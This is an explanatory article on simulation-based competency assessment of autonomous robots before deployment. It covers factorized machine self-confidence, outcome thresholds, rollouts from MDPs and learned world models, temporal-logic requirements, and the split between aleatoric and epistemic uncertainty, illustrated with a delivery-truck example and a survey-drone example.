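# Simulation-based competency assessment of autonomous robots before deployment

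## What a competency assessment before deployment is

A competency assessment before deployment is a forecast of how well an autonomous robot will carry out a particular mission. The operator, who decides whether and how to send the robot, receives the forecast before the robot sets off and need not know how the robot's software works. Engineers produce the forecast by simulating the mission many times and studying how the results vary. Researchers also call it a proficiency assessment or, because the robot's own software often does the computing, a competency self-assessment.

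*Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system* (Conlon, Acharya and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical case. A team has to survey several sites with a fixed-wing drone light enough for one person to carry. The forecast is for calm air during the first mission and adverse wind during the second, and wind at altitude can badly disturb an aircraft of that size. Before launch, the operator needs to know whether the drone will reach enough of the sites. Experience may not be enough to judge this. Soldiers who fly the Raven, a comparable aircraft, need only ten days of training and may have a poor sense of how it behaves in bad weather. An operator might overrate the drone and fail the mission, or underrate it and leave a usable aircraft on the ground.

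### The procedure in five steps

1. Fix the question. The operator picks an outcome, meaning a measurable result that matters for the mission, such as battery left or sites visited. The operator also states the operating conditions (wind, terrain, payload, starting point) and sets a threshold, written z*, which is the worst value of the outcome that would still be acceptable.
2. Draw rollouts. A rollout is one simulated run of the mission from start to finish under a given policy, and the policy is the rule or program by which the robot chooses its next action from what it knows of its situation. The rollouts come from a world model, which can be a physics simulator or a neural network trained to predict what happens next.
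3. Collect the outcomes. Each rollout yields one value, say four sites visited. Together the values form the outcome distribution, which shows how often each value occurs.
4. Compare the distribution with the threshold. The plainest comparison is the share of rollouts that meet it. Generalized outcome assessment (GOA), the method in the aircraft study, instead gives a confidence score between −1 and 1 that also reflects how far the outcomes lie above or below the threshold.
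5. Report. The software turns the result into a statement that the operator can act on, often a short verbal label.

Conlon and colleagues draw the path a little differently. Their diagram begins with the simulated runs and shows choosing a label and delivering it to the operator as separate steps. The path here starts with the question because the choice of outcome, conditions and threshold determines what every later number means.

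### Competency depends on the task, the conditions and the standard

*A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest account of Factorized Machine Self-Confidence (FaMSeC), the framework to which GOA belongs. It defines competencies as the skills and behaviours that an evaluator expects a decision-making program to need to carry out tasks to a desired standard. This is narrower than the everyday sense of competency, in which a good driver is a good driver anywhere. A competency assessment measures the degree to which the program can achieve the outcomes that the standard demands, on one task or a set of tasks.

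The evaluator can be the operator, the owner of the business, a city official or a separate piece of software. The standard is the evaluator's benchmark, such as a delivery time, a rate of successful deliveries or a tolerable number of complaints. The threshold z* is the simplest kind of standard. In FaMSeC, the program's context includes the surroundings, the starting state and the robot's hardware. On this view, an overheating processor is, like rain or traffic, a change in the conditions under which the same program has to work.

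Under this definition, competency cannot be assessed until someone has specified all these terms. Israelsen and colleagues give two sample statements about a delivery truck. In the first, the truck navigates city streets safely and carries heavy loads in hot, humid weather. In the second, it avoids a pursuer over 80 km with a 200 kg load, at no more than 50 km/h, with its roadside sensors between 0 and 30 °C. Both count as competency statements, but the general one averages over details that may determine whether a particular run succeeds. With the specific one, an operator planning a 100 km trip can see that the trip is outside the assessed range.

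### The delivery truck

Israelsen and colleagues use the truck as their example throughout. It carries doughnuts across a road network to a destination, while a motorcycle gang roams the same roads and will steal the load if it intercepts the truck. Sensors along the roads give some evidence of where the gang is. At each step the truck can go straight, turn left, turn right, go back or stay put. A detour past the sensors can locate the gang but takes longer than the direct route, which carries a higher risk of capture. The operator is a dispatcher who has no detailed knowledge of the truck and can only approve or cancel the run before it starts. An earlier paper, *Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2018), used nearly the same problem, with an unmanned vehicle leading a convoy away from a pursuer.

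The truck's software represents the problem as a Markov decision process (MDP), a standard model for choosing actions under uncertainty. An MDP has four parts:

- the states, here the positions of the truck and the gang;
- the actions, here the five moves;
- the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), which give the chance that the next state is s′ when the robot takes action a in state s;
- the rewards, numbers that encode what the designers want: −100 for each step on the road, −1,000 for capture and +1,000 for reaching the destination.

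"Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the present state and action. An algorithm called a solver takes the four parts and returns a policy, aiming for the one with the highest expected total reward. Later rewards are usually discounted, so the total is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ lies between 0 and 1. The solver can find the best policy exactly in a small problem but has to approximate it in a large one.

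A program generates rollouts from the same model. It places the truck and the gang at their starting positions, uses the policy to choose a move, draws the next positions at random according to the transition probabilities, and repeats the last two steps until the truck arrives, the gang catches it or time runs out. Another rollout from the same starting positions may end differently. Israelsen and colleagues ran 10,000 rollouts of a typical delivery under the best policy, and the total rewards fell into two clusters, one of arrivals and a slightly larger one of captures. The solver maximises the average total reward over such runs, but the assessment keeps the whole distribution because the dispatcher's decision depends on the two clusters, which an average hides.

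They then ran the truck on three road networks, with 1,000 rollouts on each. The reward function and the standard stayed the same. The standard was a total reward of at least zero, which here amounts to arriving uncaught within ten steps. On the first network, the truck could not reach the destination without being caught. The second offered few paths, so success depended on the gang happening to move the right way. The third had several routes and several ways to escape, which made success much more likely. In every case the truck followed the reward-maximizing policy for that network, so better planning software would not have helped on the first one. The truck's competence varied because the maps differed, and the dispatcher could not have discovered this by inspecting the truck.

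Some changes to a mission matter much less. As Israelsen and colleagues remark, a truck that can deliver doughnuts can probably deliver bread or medical supplies in similar circumstances, since the cargo does not make the driving harder. A late demand to save fuel or avoid potholes matters more if the designers never allowed for it. Rollouts also contain only what the designers put into the model, so no number of them will reveal the effect of freak weather on the roadside sensors if nobody modelled it.

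### From hand-set values to simulated outcomes

Hutchins, Cummings and colleagues coined the term "machine self-confidence" in 2015 for an indicator of how capable a system is of doing its task. The term does not imply that the system has feelings. In their version, human experts set the indicator's values by hand, and the supervisor saw them on a display. Israelsen and Ahmed (2022) object in *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* that experts would have to assign values in advance for every situation the robot might meet.

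In his 2016 master's thesis at the University of Colorado Boulder, Matthew Aitken replaced the expert's judgement with a calculation. *Toward Transparent Communication of Machine Self-Confidence for Uncertain Decision-Making* (McGinley and Ahmed, 2020) summarises the method, which compares the amounts by which a policy's total rewards exceed a minimum with the amounts by which they fall short. In his 2019 doctoral thesis, Brett Israelsen added a measure of how good the policy itself is, and tested both measures with 255 paid participants who had to decide whether to dispatch the truck.

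Aitken's method still asked the operator for a threshold in arbitrary units of reward. The 2018 convoy example deducted 1 point per step and the delivery truck example deducted 100, though both used the same 1,000 points for success and for capture. A threshold of zero therefore meant arriving within 1,000 steps in the convoy example and within 10 in the delivery example. An operator who has never seen the reward function cannot set such a threshold sensibly. *Generalizing Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Conlon, Acharya and colleagues, 2022) introduced GOA to avoid this problem, using a simulated drone with a learned world model. With GOA, the operator sets the threshold on the outcome itself, such as the battery level at the end of the flight. The 2025 aircraft study extended the work from a single target to several, in calm and in adverse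 wind.

DARPA, the US defence research agency, supported part of this research through its Competency-Aware Machine Learning programme. 5G Technology World's *Fostering human machine partnerships* lists the operators' questions that the programme was meant to address: when to let the machine do its job, when to supervise it, and which machine or combination of machines suits the task.

### The five factors of FaMSeC

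FaMSeC divides machine self-confidence into five factors, and GOA covers one of them, expected outcome assessment. Alignment with user intent concerns whether the software has translated the operator's wishes into the right task, for example into a suitable reward function. Model and data validity is how closely the model's predictions match what the robot observes. Solver quality rates the policy against what a trusted solver with more computing time would achieve. Expected outcome assessment takes the policy as given and rates the range of outcomes it leads to. Historical performance and experience takes into account earlier missions by the robot and by similar robots.

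Israelsen and colleagues give full implementations only for outcome assessment and solver quality. For model validity, they point to a "surprise index" that Conlon and others have used on mobile robots. The index drops when the robot meets events its model rated as very unlikely. They leave user intent and past experience as open problems. On intent, they say nobody has a straightforward way to check whether an MDP includes everything relevant about a task.

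The gaps affect how much an outcome score can be trusted, because a bad model or policy makes the score unreliable. This dependence is one-way, so a low outcome score is no reason to doubt the model. Published scores have mostly been computed on the assumption that the other factors are sound. FaMSeC also covers only decision-making and assumes that perception works, so a truck that misjudges its own position could earn a high score and still drive into the gang.

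### How the forecast differs from a benchmark score and a safety certificate

*Can you do this?* (2020) distinguishes a robot's self-assessment before a task, which helps people decide what the robot should do, from progress updates during the task and a retrospective discussion afterwards. A forecast made before the task has to rely on a model because the mission has not yet produced any data.

A benchmark score is also available before launch, but it averages a robot's results over a fixed set of test tasks. This average is useful for comparing two robots in a catalogue, but it can mislead the dispatcher. A success rate averaged over the three road networks would not describe any of them, least of all the one where delivery is impossible. A few good performances by a person usually justify a broader judgement of their ability. Israelsen and colleagues quote the roboticist Rodney Brooks,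 who warns that the same inference does not work for AI systems.

Safety certificates are based on a different standard. In aviation, according to ASTM's *AC377 Safety Intent White Paper*, certification starts from a "certification basis" that states the desired safety outcome for the aircraft, with more prescriptive requirements beneath it. The certificate applies to the aircraft, whatever job it flies. Certifiers have trouble extending this approach to autonomous systems because their behaviour is not deterministic and their surroundings are complex. University of Colorado Boulder's *User-Adaptive Assurances for Enhancing Trust* contrasts certification with the way societies license people, on fairly sparse tests, partly because testing someone in every possible situation would cost too much and partly because people already place some trust in human operators.

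Software can also be licensed. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control with a Regulated Assessment Framework* (2026) tests AI agents in three half-hour simulations while an instructor watches and grades each competency on a four-point scale. A certified assessor then reviews the reports, and an agent passes only if it is satisfactory in every competency. Like a mission forecast, the test relies on simulation, but its exercises come from a training course and its result is a general pass or fail. It does not include an operator's threshold or the conditions on a particular day.

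Formal verification can go further than any of these by proving mathematically whether a program meets its specification, at least where chance plays no part. Under the kind of uncertainty the truck faces, the computation grows quickly and the guarantees usually weaken to statements about probabilities. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge that FaMSeC currently offers no formal guarantees and see it as complementary to formal verification. A drone may have every certificate it needs and still be unlikely to reach its sites in tomorrow's wind.

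## Turning an operator's question into a measurable outcome

Suppose the operator of the survey drone asks, "Will it finish with enough battery?" A simulator cannot answer this, because nobody has defined "finish" or "enough". Conlon and colleagues ask instead whether the drone will complete the mission with 40% or more of its battery remaining. Even this version relies on choices that they made elsewhere in the study:

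- The measured quantity is the battery level at the end of the run, as a percentage of a full charge.
- More is better.
- The threshold z* is 40%, and a run that ends at exactly 40% passes.
- The run ends after 60 seconds.
- The drone starts from a fixed point with a full battery and no payload, in still air or in a steady wind of about 7 m/s. Its initial orientation and speed vary from run to run.

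Changing any of these can change the answer. When Conlon and colleagues changed only the wind, the average battery level at the end fell from 52% to 27%, from above the threshold to below it. The time limit matters as much. They tuned the simulated battery to last about 60 seconds at full thrust, but a real Raven can fly for more than an hour. Their result therefore does not carry over to an hour's flight. "Finish" here means only that 60 seconds have passed, wherever the drone is. An operator who needs the drone to return has to include the flight home in the outcome, which requires different rollouts.

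### Why the robot's own reward is a poor outcome

A threshold on the total reward would not measure how much battery the drone has left, although it would be convenient because the software already computes that total for every rollout. The drone earns 10 for each new target it passes within 25 m, a safety term with a weight of 0.01 penalises hitting the ground, and a battery term adds 0.004 for every one-second step in which the battery level is zero or higher. The battery term adds at most 0.24 over the whole mission, less than a fortieth of the reward for one target, and it is the same at 90% charge as at 5%. An operator who saw a total of 30.24 could work out that the drone had reached three targets, but not how much battery it had left.

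The weights are also arbitrary, so a threshold of zero meant different things in the convoy and delivery truck examples. Israelsen and colleagues describe rewards as tuning knobs that designers adjust until the robot behaves acceptably, and infinitely many settings produce the same behaviour.

Adding rewards also mixes good events with bad ones. The delivery truck loses 100 points per step, so a truck that spends 25 steps evading the gang and then delivers its load scores 1,000 − 2,500 = −1,500. A truck caught after three steps scores −300 − 1,000 = −1,300. The dispatcher would prefer the delivery, but the capture has the higher total. Israelsen and colleagues make a related point about this example, that the total mostly reflects how quickly the truck arrives and obscures how well it evades the gang.

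### A separate utility for the evaluator

FaMSeC addresses this with a second utility function, or "meta-utility", which plays no part in choosing the robot's actions. The function M(O, O_des) expresses how the evaluator values the gap between the outcomes O that the policy produces and the outcomes O_des that the evaluator wants. The evaluator can define it before or after the solver has found a policy. The evaluator also has more freedom than in designing a reward, because the meta-utility only has to grade an existing policy, and no solver has to compute a good policy from it in reasonable time.

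Israelsen and colleagues attach two conditions to the comparison. It should match the way people judge uncertain gains and losses, which differs from maximising an average. It should also rank policies in the same order as the robot's own objective. If V₁ and V₂ are the expected total rewards of two policies, then V₁ ≥ V₂ should hold exactly when M(O₁, O_des) ≥ M(O₂, O_des). Designers can test this second condition by deliberately weakening the policy of a robot they know to be good at a task and checking that the score does not rise.

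The second condition is hard to satisfy when the meta-utility covers a single outcome. A policy that drains the battery to reach a fourth target earns the drone more reward but does worse on the 40% question, so the operator would want the score to drop. Israelsen and colleagues present the condition as an ideal, and it is probably most useful as a warning sign. When the score and the reward rank two policies differently, either the score is faulty or the reward omits something the operator cares about.

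### Sorting outcomes into ranked classes

Outcomes come in different units, and for some of them lower values are better. GOA therefore groups raw values that count as equally good into classes and numbers the classes from worst to best. In one of Conlon and colleagues' examples, a final battery level of 0–10% has rank 1 and a level of 10–20% has rank 2. An operator who requires at least 10% sets z* = 2. The classes must cover every possible value without overlapping, so someone must decide which class includes a level of exactly 10%.

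The order is reversed for the time taken to reach the first target. A drone that arrives after x seconds gets rank 60 − x, so a limit of 20 seconds becomes z* = 40. In adverse wind, the drone might reach no target and so have no arrival time. For the truck, Israelsen and colleagues suggest assigning an arbitrarily large time to runs in which it is captured. With ranks, the analyst can make "never" the lowest class instead of inventing a number of seconds.

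The width of the classes also matters. Conlon and colleagues gave each percentage point of battery its own class, though they mention two halves, 0–50% and 51–100%, as an alternative. With only two classes, the operator couldn't ask about 40%, and a run that ended at 2% would count the same as one that ended at 49%. The numbering affects GOA's confidence score too, because the score weights each run by how many ranks it is from the threshold.

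A class can also combine several measures. For the drone, rank 1 could be fewer than three targets, rank 2 three or more targets with less than 40% battery remaining, and rank 3 three or more targets with at least 40% remaining. This ranking reflects a preference for targets over battery, since a run with two targets and a nearly full battery ranks below a run with three targets and an empty one. An operator who needed the drone again that afternoon might reverse that order.

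### When two requirements must hold in the same run

Conlon and colleagues assessed battery, arrival time and number of targets separately. An operator who gets favourable answers about battery and targets may conclude that the drone will manage both, but the favourable results may come from different runs.

Suppose 15 of 25 rollouts end with enough battery and 15 of 25 reach enough targets. The number that do both could be anything from 5 to 15. In general, if a share p meets one requirement and a share q meets the other, the share that meets both lies between max(0, p + q − 1) and min(p, q). Multiplying the two shares gives the right answer only if the outcomes are independent. For a drone they probably are not, since flying to another target uses battery power.

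In calm air, the drone reached three targets in almost every rollout, so the share of rollouts that met both requirements is close to the share that met the battery requirement. In adverse wind, both outcomes varied widely, and the joint share cannot be calculated from the two published distributions. The analyst can find it without extra simulation by keeping all the measurements from each rollout together and checking both requirements on the same run, for example with the three combined classes above.

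Designers can also address conflicting goals during planning. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025) describes methods that generate policies with different trade-offs between battery life and mission time. The operator can then choose among these policies, whereas an assessment only evaluates the one the robot already has.

### Where the task will fail, and how long it will take

Some useful questions have no threshold. Frasca and Scheutz (2022), in *A Framework for Robot Self-Assessment of Expected Task Performance*, built a system that answers three questions: how likely the robot is to complete a task, which action is most likely to fail, and how long the task will take. The first concerns a yes-or-no outcome, and the third gives a number for which an operator could set a limit. The second gives a category with no order from better to worse, so it does not fit into ranked classes. It may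 still be the most useful of the three to someone who can fix the weak step.

The system needs a task made up of named steps to locate a failure. Engineers write the task as a script of actions and list the conditions that must hold before each action and those that should hold after it. Each time the robot performs an action, it records how long the action took and which conditions resulted. A simulated run then goes through the script, draws each action's result and duration from these records, and stops when an action fails or its starting conditions do not hold.

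Frasca and Scheutz simulate the whole script instead of multiplying the steps' chances of success, because the steps are not independent and an early mistake can cause a failure much later. In their example, the robot loses its grip on a parts caddy but can still drive to the assembly desk, since driving does not require holding anything. The script fails only when the robot tries to put the caddy down.

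They tested the system on a competition task in which a one-armed mobile robot collects parts in a small arena. The robot practised fetching each object 25 times and assembling a full caddy 25 times. They compared 15 simulated runs with 15 real ones for two tasks. For fetching a large gear, the system accurately predicted the chance of success and correctly identified picking up the gear as the step most likely to fail. With only 15 runs, however, a single result shifts the estimate by almost seven percentage points. The predicted durations were close to the real ones, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of about 0.3 (this measures how far two distributions differ and is zero if they are identical).

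For the longer task of assembling and delivering a caddy, the divergence was 4.9. In the real trials, the robot also failed in a way the simulations had not predicted, when its motion planner could not find a path for the arm to grasp the finished caddy. The simulation draws on the robot's past experience, so it will miss such failures until they appear in the records. Frasca and Scheutz expect more practice to add them.

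The three answers also need to be read together because the program reports a duration for failed runs as well as completed ones. A short run may be one that failed early.

### Requirements about order and timing

An operator may care about what happens during a run as well as how it ends. For instance, the operator may want the drone to survey the bridge before the dam and never enter a restricted zone. Temporal logic expresses such requirements by adding operators for time to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not". The main ones are ◇ (eventually), □ (always) and U (until). "Survey the bridge and never enter the zone" becomes ◇bridge ∧ □¬zone, where "bridge" and "zone" are true whenever the drone is at those places.

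Writing temporal logic formulas takes care. *Grammar-Forced Translation of Natural Language to Temporal Logic using LLMs* (2025) translates "Go to the red room and push the box into the green room" as ◇(red_room ∧ ◇green_room). This formula requires the robot to reach the red room and then, at some point, the green room. It allows an earlier visit to the green room, and forbidding that would take a further clause, ¬green_room U red_room. If "green_room" records only the robot's position, a run would pass even if the robot left the box behind.

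The standard version, linear temporal logic (LTL), applies to endless sequences, so a 60-second rollout cannot show that a drone will never reach the dam. Signal temporal logic (STL) adds time limits and numerical measurements. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReasonSTL*, define it on finite recordings, which suits rollouts. F[a,b] means "at some moment between a and b", and G[a,b] means "at every moment between a and b". The drone operator's battery and arrival questions can then go into one formula:

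G[0,60](battery ≥ 40) ∧ F[0,20](distance to nearest target < 25)

A program checks the recorded states of each rollout and returns true only if that run meets both parts of the requirement. The outcome therefore has two ranked classes, and the share of true results estimates the chance that the robot meets the full requirement. A run that ends with 39% battery and one that ends with 3% both count as failures, so an operator who cares about margins should keep the raw values too.

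Model-checking tools have long accepted such questions. *Adaptive Human-Robot Collaborative Missions using Hybrid Task Planning* (2025) gives the query P=?[F "success"], which computes the probability of eventually reaching a state labelled "success". An exact calculation has to cover every reachable state, which is impractical for most complete robot systems. *AS2FM* (Henkel, Lampacrescia and colleagues, 2025) therefore translates models of a robot's software and surroundings into a form that lets existing tools check a temporal-logic property by simulation. In a case study with a robot arm, this found design faults in under a second on an ordinary computer.

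### Translating the operator's words

Few operators can write these formulas, so one solution is to let them write requirements in restricted English. *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues, 2025) extends a NASA tool called FRET, in which the user completes a sentence by filling in fixed slots for the condition, the probability, the timing and the required response. Fixed rules then turn the sentence into a formula. The researchers tested these rules on randomly generated models and evaluated the tool on more than 300 requirements from research and industry.

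Mavridou and colleagues found a problem with conditional requirements that also applies to rollouts. Under the requirement "if a gust hits, land within ten seconds, with probability at least 0.9", if only 5 of 100 rollouts contain a gust, the other 95 satisfy the requirement automatically, and the drone passes even if it misses the ten-second limit in all 5 runs with a gust. Mavridou and colleagues therefore attach the probability to the response alone. An analyst counting rollouts would do the equivalent by dividing the number of timely landings after a gust by 5 instead of 100.

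Free wording is more convenient but less reliable. Recent translators work on commands and written requirements, but the formula for "visit A, then B" is the same whether the operator is ordering the visit or asking whether it will succeed. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) uses a small classifier that runs on the robot. For most tasks, the classifier answers a fixed set of multiple-choice questions, such as whether the command names a place to avoid, and a program assembles the formula from the answers. The researchers count a translation as correct only if it is logically equivalent to the intended formula.

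Ye and colleagues study translation into STL, which also requires converting "within half an hour" to 1,800 seconds and feet to metres. Their language model calls separate tools for the arithmetic. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) tests translation that depends on context.

| Test | Specialised translator | Best general-purpose model in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Commands for a mine rover, fixed vocabulary (Schön and colleagues) | 95.4% | 97.2% (Claude Opus 5.5) |
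| Robot commands with new place and object names (Schön and colleagues) | 80.0% | 91.0% (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| Sentences whose formulas have unfamiliar structures (Schön and colleagues) | 66.3% | 74.0% (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| Hand-written requirements with units and time limits (Ye and colleagues) | 54% | 53% (Claude Opus 4.7) |
| Translation that depends on context (*NeuroNL2LTL*) | 27.8% | 15.4% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |

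The rows are not directly comparable, and the models in the last two are older. Scores also depend on the scoring method. On another set of English requirements, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 26% with automatic matching, but 53% on a sample of 100 when human checkers accepted any formula with the right meaning. Still, the best results come from a narrow task, in which the mine rover's commands fall into eleven families and can refer to 36 possible facts. A language model, rather than miners, paraphrased the test commands.

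Automatic checks catch few of the errors. In the *NeuroNL2LTL* test, 93.7% of the outputs were grammatical formulas and 86.2% were also satisfiable and not trivially true, but only about a quarter had the intended meaning. If an assessment used a formula with the wrong meaning, the rollouts would give a precise answer to a question the operator had not asked.

An operator's question can be ambiguous. "If the battery drops below 40%" may refer to the moment the charge crosses 40% or to the whole time it stays below, and Ye and colleagues have to label the two differently. It therefore makes sense to show operators the interpreted question in plain words before the rollouts start. FRET's editor already displays an explanation of each requirement next to its formula.

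## Producing the rollouts: simulators and learned world models

Once the operator has chosen the question, the analyst needs simulated runs to answer it. A single run is a simple loop, but it is harder to decide what should vary between runs, which model supplies the next state, what counts as success and which conditions to simulate.

### One rollout, step by step

*Competency Assessment for Autonomous Agents using Deep Generative Models* (Acharya, Russell and Ahmed, 2022) gives the loop as an algorithm. Its main test robot, Pusher, is a simulated two-joint arm that has to push a ball to a target.

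1. The program takes the starting state s₀, here the positions and speeds of the arm and the ball. This is the only real observation it receives.
2. The robot's planner generates many short sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, scores them with the reward function and returns the first action of the best sequence.
3. The world model takes the states and actions so far and draws the next state at random from its predicted distribution.
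4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the robot completes the task or time runs out.
5. The program saves the whole run and extracts the outcome, for example how long the ball took to reach the target.

Acharya and colleagues produced 100 rollouts from one starting position. The ball reached the target within 15 seconds in 83% of them and went faster than 0.8 m/s in 4%. The program saves complete runs, so the analyst can answer a new question about speed without rerunning the simulation.

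The planner uses one model to choose actions, and a second, the world model, determines what happens in the run. In the delivery truck example, the same MDP serves as both, so the planner's model of the gang matches the gang's simulated behavior. These rollouts therefore can't reveal failures caused by errors in the planner's model. To test for such failures, an analyst can run the same policy in a world model where the gang behaves differently.

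### What varies between runs

Rollouts from the same model can differ for several reasons:

- The starting state may vary, such as the drone's speed and orientation at launch.
- Disturbances push the robot off course during the run. For Pusher, Acharya and colleagues added random errors to the motor commands, with a standard deviation of up to 20% of the permitted range.
- Sensor noise makes the policy act on a wrong estimate of the state. The truck rollouts leave this out, because Israelsen and colleagues assume for simplicity that the truck always knows where the gang is.
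- Some physical parameters are unknown. In one version of Pusher, the arm's strength varied between 50% and 100%, and the world model received no information about it.
- The planner may make random choices of its own. Many robots use Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures and finds better actions the longer it runs. In the rollouts, the planner should get only as much computing time as it will have on the robot. Otherwise the forecast describes a better planner than the one the operator is sending.

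The spread of simulated outcomes depends on how often the program draws a value, as well as on the range it draws from. Suppose the rate at which a drone uses its battery is uncertain by 0.1 percentage points per second (one standard deviation). If the error comes from an unweighed payload, the program should draw it once per run. After 60 seconds, the battery level is then uncertain by 60 × 0.1 = 6 points. If the program instead draws a new error every second, high and low values mostly cancel out, and the uncertainty is only √60 × 0.1 ≈ 0.8 points. The drone might then never end below the threshold, even if it often does with a single draw per run.

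### Chance in the world and ignorance about the model

Gusts and other random disturbances cause what researchers call aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance about the model. It arises when engineers have too little data or the wrong parameters, or when the robot faces conditions unlike any in the data. More data can reduce epistemic uncertainty but does not remove aleatoric uncertainty.

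A single success percentage can hide disagreement between models. Suppose an engineer trains five neural networks on the same flight recordings, and all five fit equally well. In one case, each network predicts that the drone will succeed 80% of the time. In another, four networks predict certain success and one predicts certain failure. Pooling the rollouts gives 80% in both cases. In the first case, an operator who flies ten missions can expect about two failures. In the second, the operator should expect either ten successes or ten failures, and one test flight would show which.

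*Uncertainty Quantification for Competency Assessment of Autonomous Agents* (Acharya, Russell and Ahmed, 2022) separates uncertainty due to chance from uncertainty due to ignorance using entropy, a measure of how spread out a prediction is. For outcomes with probabilities p, the entropy is −Σ p log₂ p, in bits. The entropy of the pooled prediction is the total uncertainty, and the average entropy of the individual networks' predictions is the part due to chance. The difference is the part due to ignorance. In the example, the total is 0.72 bits in both cases. All of it is due to chance when the networks agree on 80%, and all of it is due to ignorance when they split four to one.

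Acharya and colleagues applied this to Pusher, using an ensemble of networks to forecast whether the arm would get the ball to its target within 30 seconds:

| Situation | Chance (bits) | Ignorance (bits) | Forecast success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbances | 0.129 | 0.376 | 99.6% |
| Random errors in the motor commands | 0.286 | 0.508 | 75.2% |
| States outside the range of the training data | 0.153 | 0.690 | 84.3% |

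The networks' predictions differed most for the unfamiliar states, so the 84.3% forecast has the weakest support of the three. A single network would not have shown this difference. An operator who saw only the last column would nevertheless prefer the unfamiliar states to the noisy motors.

Physics simulators have the same problem when nobody has measured a parameter such as ground friction. The analyst can repeat the whole batch of rollouts at each of several plausible friction values and report the range of success rates. A single average would hide how much the success rate depends on friction.

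### Physics simulators and reconstructed scenes

A physics simulator calculates the next state from equations of motion. Engineers must supply the masses, friction coefficients and shapes of the robot and everything it may touch. The survey *Robotic Video World Models* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2026) explains that simulators simplify the physics to keep the computation manageable, and that they handle cloth and other soft objects poorly. Preparing the virtual objects is also expensive.

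Most of this effort comes before the first rollout, after which a simulator can run many trials in parallel. By contrast, one evaluation on a real robot took 100 hours of human work for 2,500 trials, or about 2.4 minutes per trial.

A simulator applies the same equations at every step, so objects do not vanish halfway through a run. Its errors come mostly from wrong parameters, and they accumulate. If the simulated battery drains 5% too slowly, the predicted level is 3 percentage points too high by the time the real drone has used 60% of its charge. Small errors matter more during contact, because a slight error in where the arm touches the ball can send the ball in another direction.

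A general-purpose virtual landscape may not resemble the place where the robot will work, so engineers can reconstruct the real site from photographs or scans and run the simulation in the reconstruction. One technique, Gaussian splatting, represents a scene as a large number of soft coloured blobs fitted to photographs. This captures shapes and appearance, but not how heavy a crate is or how slippery the floor is. Someone has to supply those values, and the reconstruction goes out of date when people move things. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GigaWorld-1*, consider the cost of building a separate digital copy of every scene prohibitive. That objection is weaker for a warehouse where a robot will work for years than for a disaster site it will visit once.

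### Neural networks that predict the robot's state

Engineers can train a neural network on recordings of the robot's states and actions instead of writing equations. Here the state is a short list of numbers, with 12 for Pusher and 17 for a simulated drone in later work by the same group, where they include wind, temperature and battery percentage. In their 2022 study of generative models, Acharya and colleagues trained the network on random actions so that it would work with any policy and any task. A skilled policy may still reach states that random actions rarely produce, where the network has little data on which to base its predictions.

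The world model is a recurrent variational autoencoder (VAE), where "recurrent" means that it carries a memory of the run from one step to the next. At each step, the model draws a set of random numbers, called a latent variable. The network's decoder combines these numbers with the state, the action and the memory to produce the next state, so different draws lead to different futures. A second part of the network, the encoder, is used only during training, to infer which latent values would account for each recorded run.

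They compared this model with two simpler networks on 1,000 starting conditions, using the Brier score. This is the average of (f − o)², where f is the forecast probability of success and o is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Lower is better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. On Pusher, the recurrent VAE averaged 0.088. A deterministic network with memory scored 0.162; it produces the same run every time, so its forecasts can only be 0% or 100%. A network without memory, which predicts a bell curve for each next state, scored 0.199.

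The scores of the VAE and the network without memory differed most, in relative terms, when the arm's strength was hidden (0.060 and 0.211). As in the battery example, the likely reason is that a model with memory can keep the arm weak for a whole run, whereas a model without memory in effect draws a new strength at every step.

A learned world model's errors compound over a long run because each predicted state becomes the input for the next prediction. Using a single bell curve to predict each state makes this worse. If a glancing blow can send a ball left or right, for example, the curve puts most of its probability in between, where the ball seldom goes.

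Scarce data causes a different error. When a single network is trained on few recordings, the randomness it predicts can include errors caused by the lack of data. Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2023), in *Learning to Forecast Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainties over Long Horizon Trajectories*, address this by first training several networks to predict complete runs. They then pick one network at random, subtract its prediction from the recorded run, and train a VAE on the remainders. Each forecast adds a remainder sampled from the VAE to one network's prediction, so randomness and disagreement between the networks are represented separately.

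The researchers tested 250 scenarios for each robot, in which Pusher had to deliver the ball in time and the drone had to reach a location in time. The drone carried a payload whose mass varied from run to run and did not appear in the state. The Brier scores were:

| World model | Pusher, more data | Pusher, a tenth of the data | Drone, more data | Drone, less data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several networks plus a VAE for the remainders | 0.072 | 0.061 | 0.190 | 0.245 |
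| Recurrent VAE alone | 0.391 | 0.439 | 0.272 | 0.327 |
| Bell curve at each step, no memory | 0.416 | 0.539 | 0.712 | 0.782 |

The two-stage model did best throughout, but with little data its drone forecasts were barely better than always answering 50%. The models that scored above 0.7 were often confident and wrong. The recurrent VAE had averaged 0.088 on Pusher the year before but scored 0.391 or worse here, on a task with a different success criterion. Accuracy on one question is therefore weak evidence of accuracy on another, even for the same robot. The "actual" runs in these tests also came from simulators, so the scores do not measure agreement with real robots.

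### Video models

Many recent robot arms choose their actions from camera images, so a world model for them has to produce images. A video model generates what the cameras would see next, given the earlier images and the robot's actions. Ma and colleagues start from the first frame of a recorded episode and let the policy choose an action. The video model then generates a short segment, which the policy uses to choose its next action. They repeat this for 20 to 30 segments to produce a full episode.

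This approach avoids modelling every object by hand, and it can depict cloth and other soft materials that are hard to simulate with physics engines. But it needs a great deal of data and computing. Ma and colleagues trained their model on about 12,980 hours of video, including robot demonstrations, recordings of human hands and general footage of physical events.

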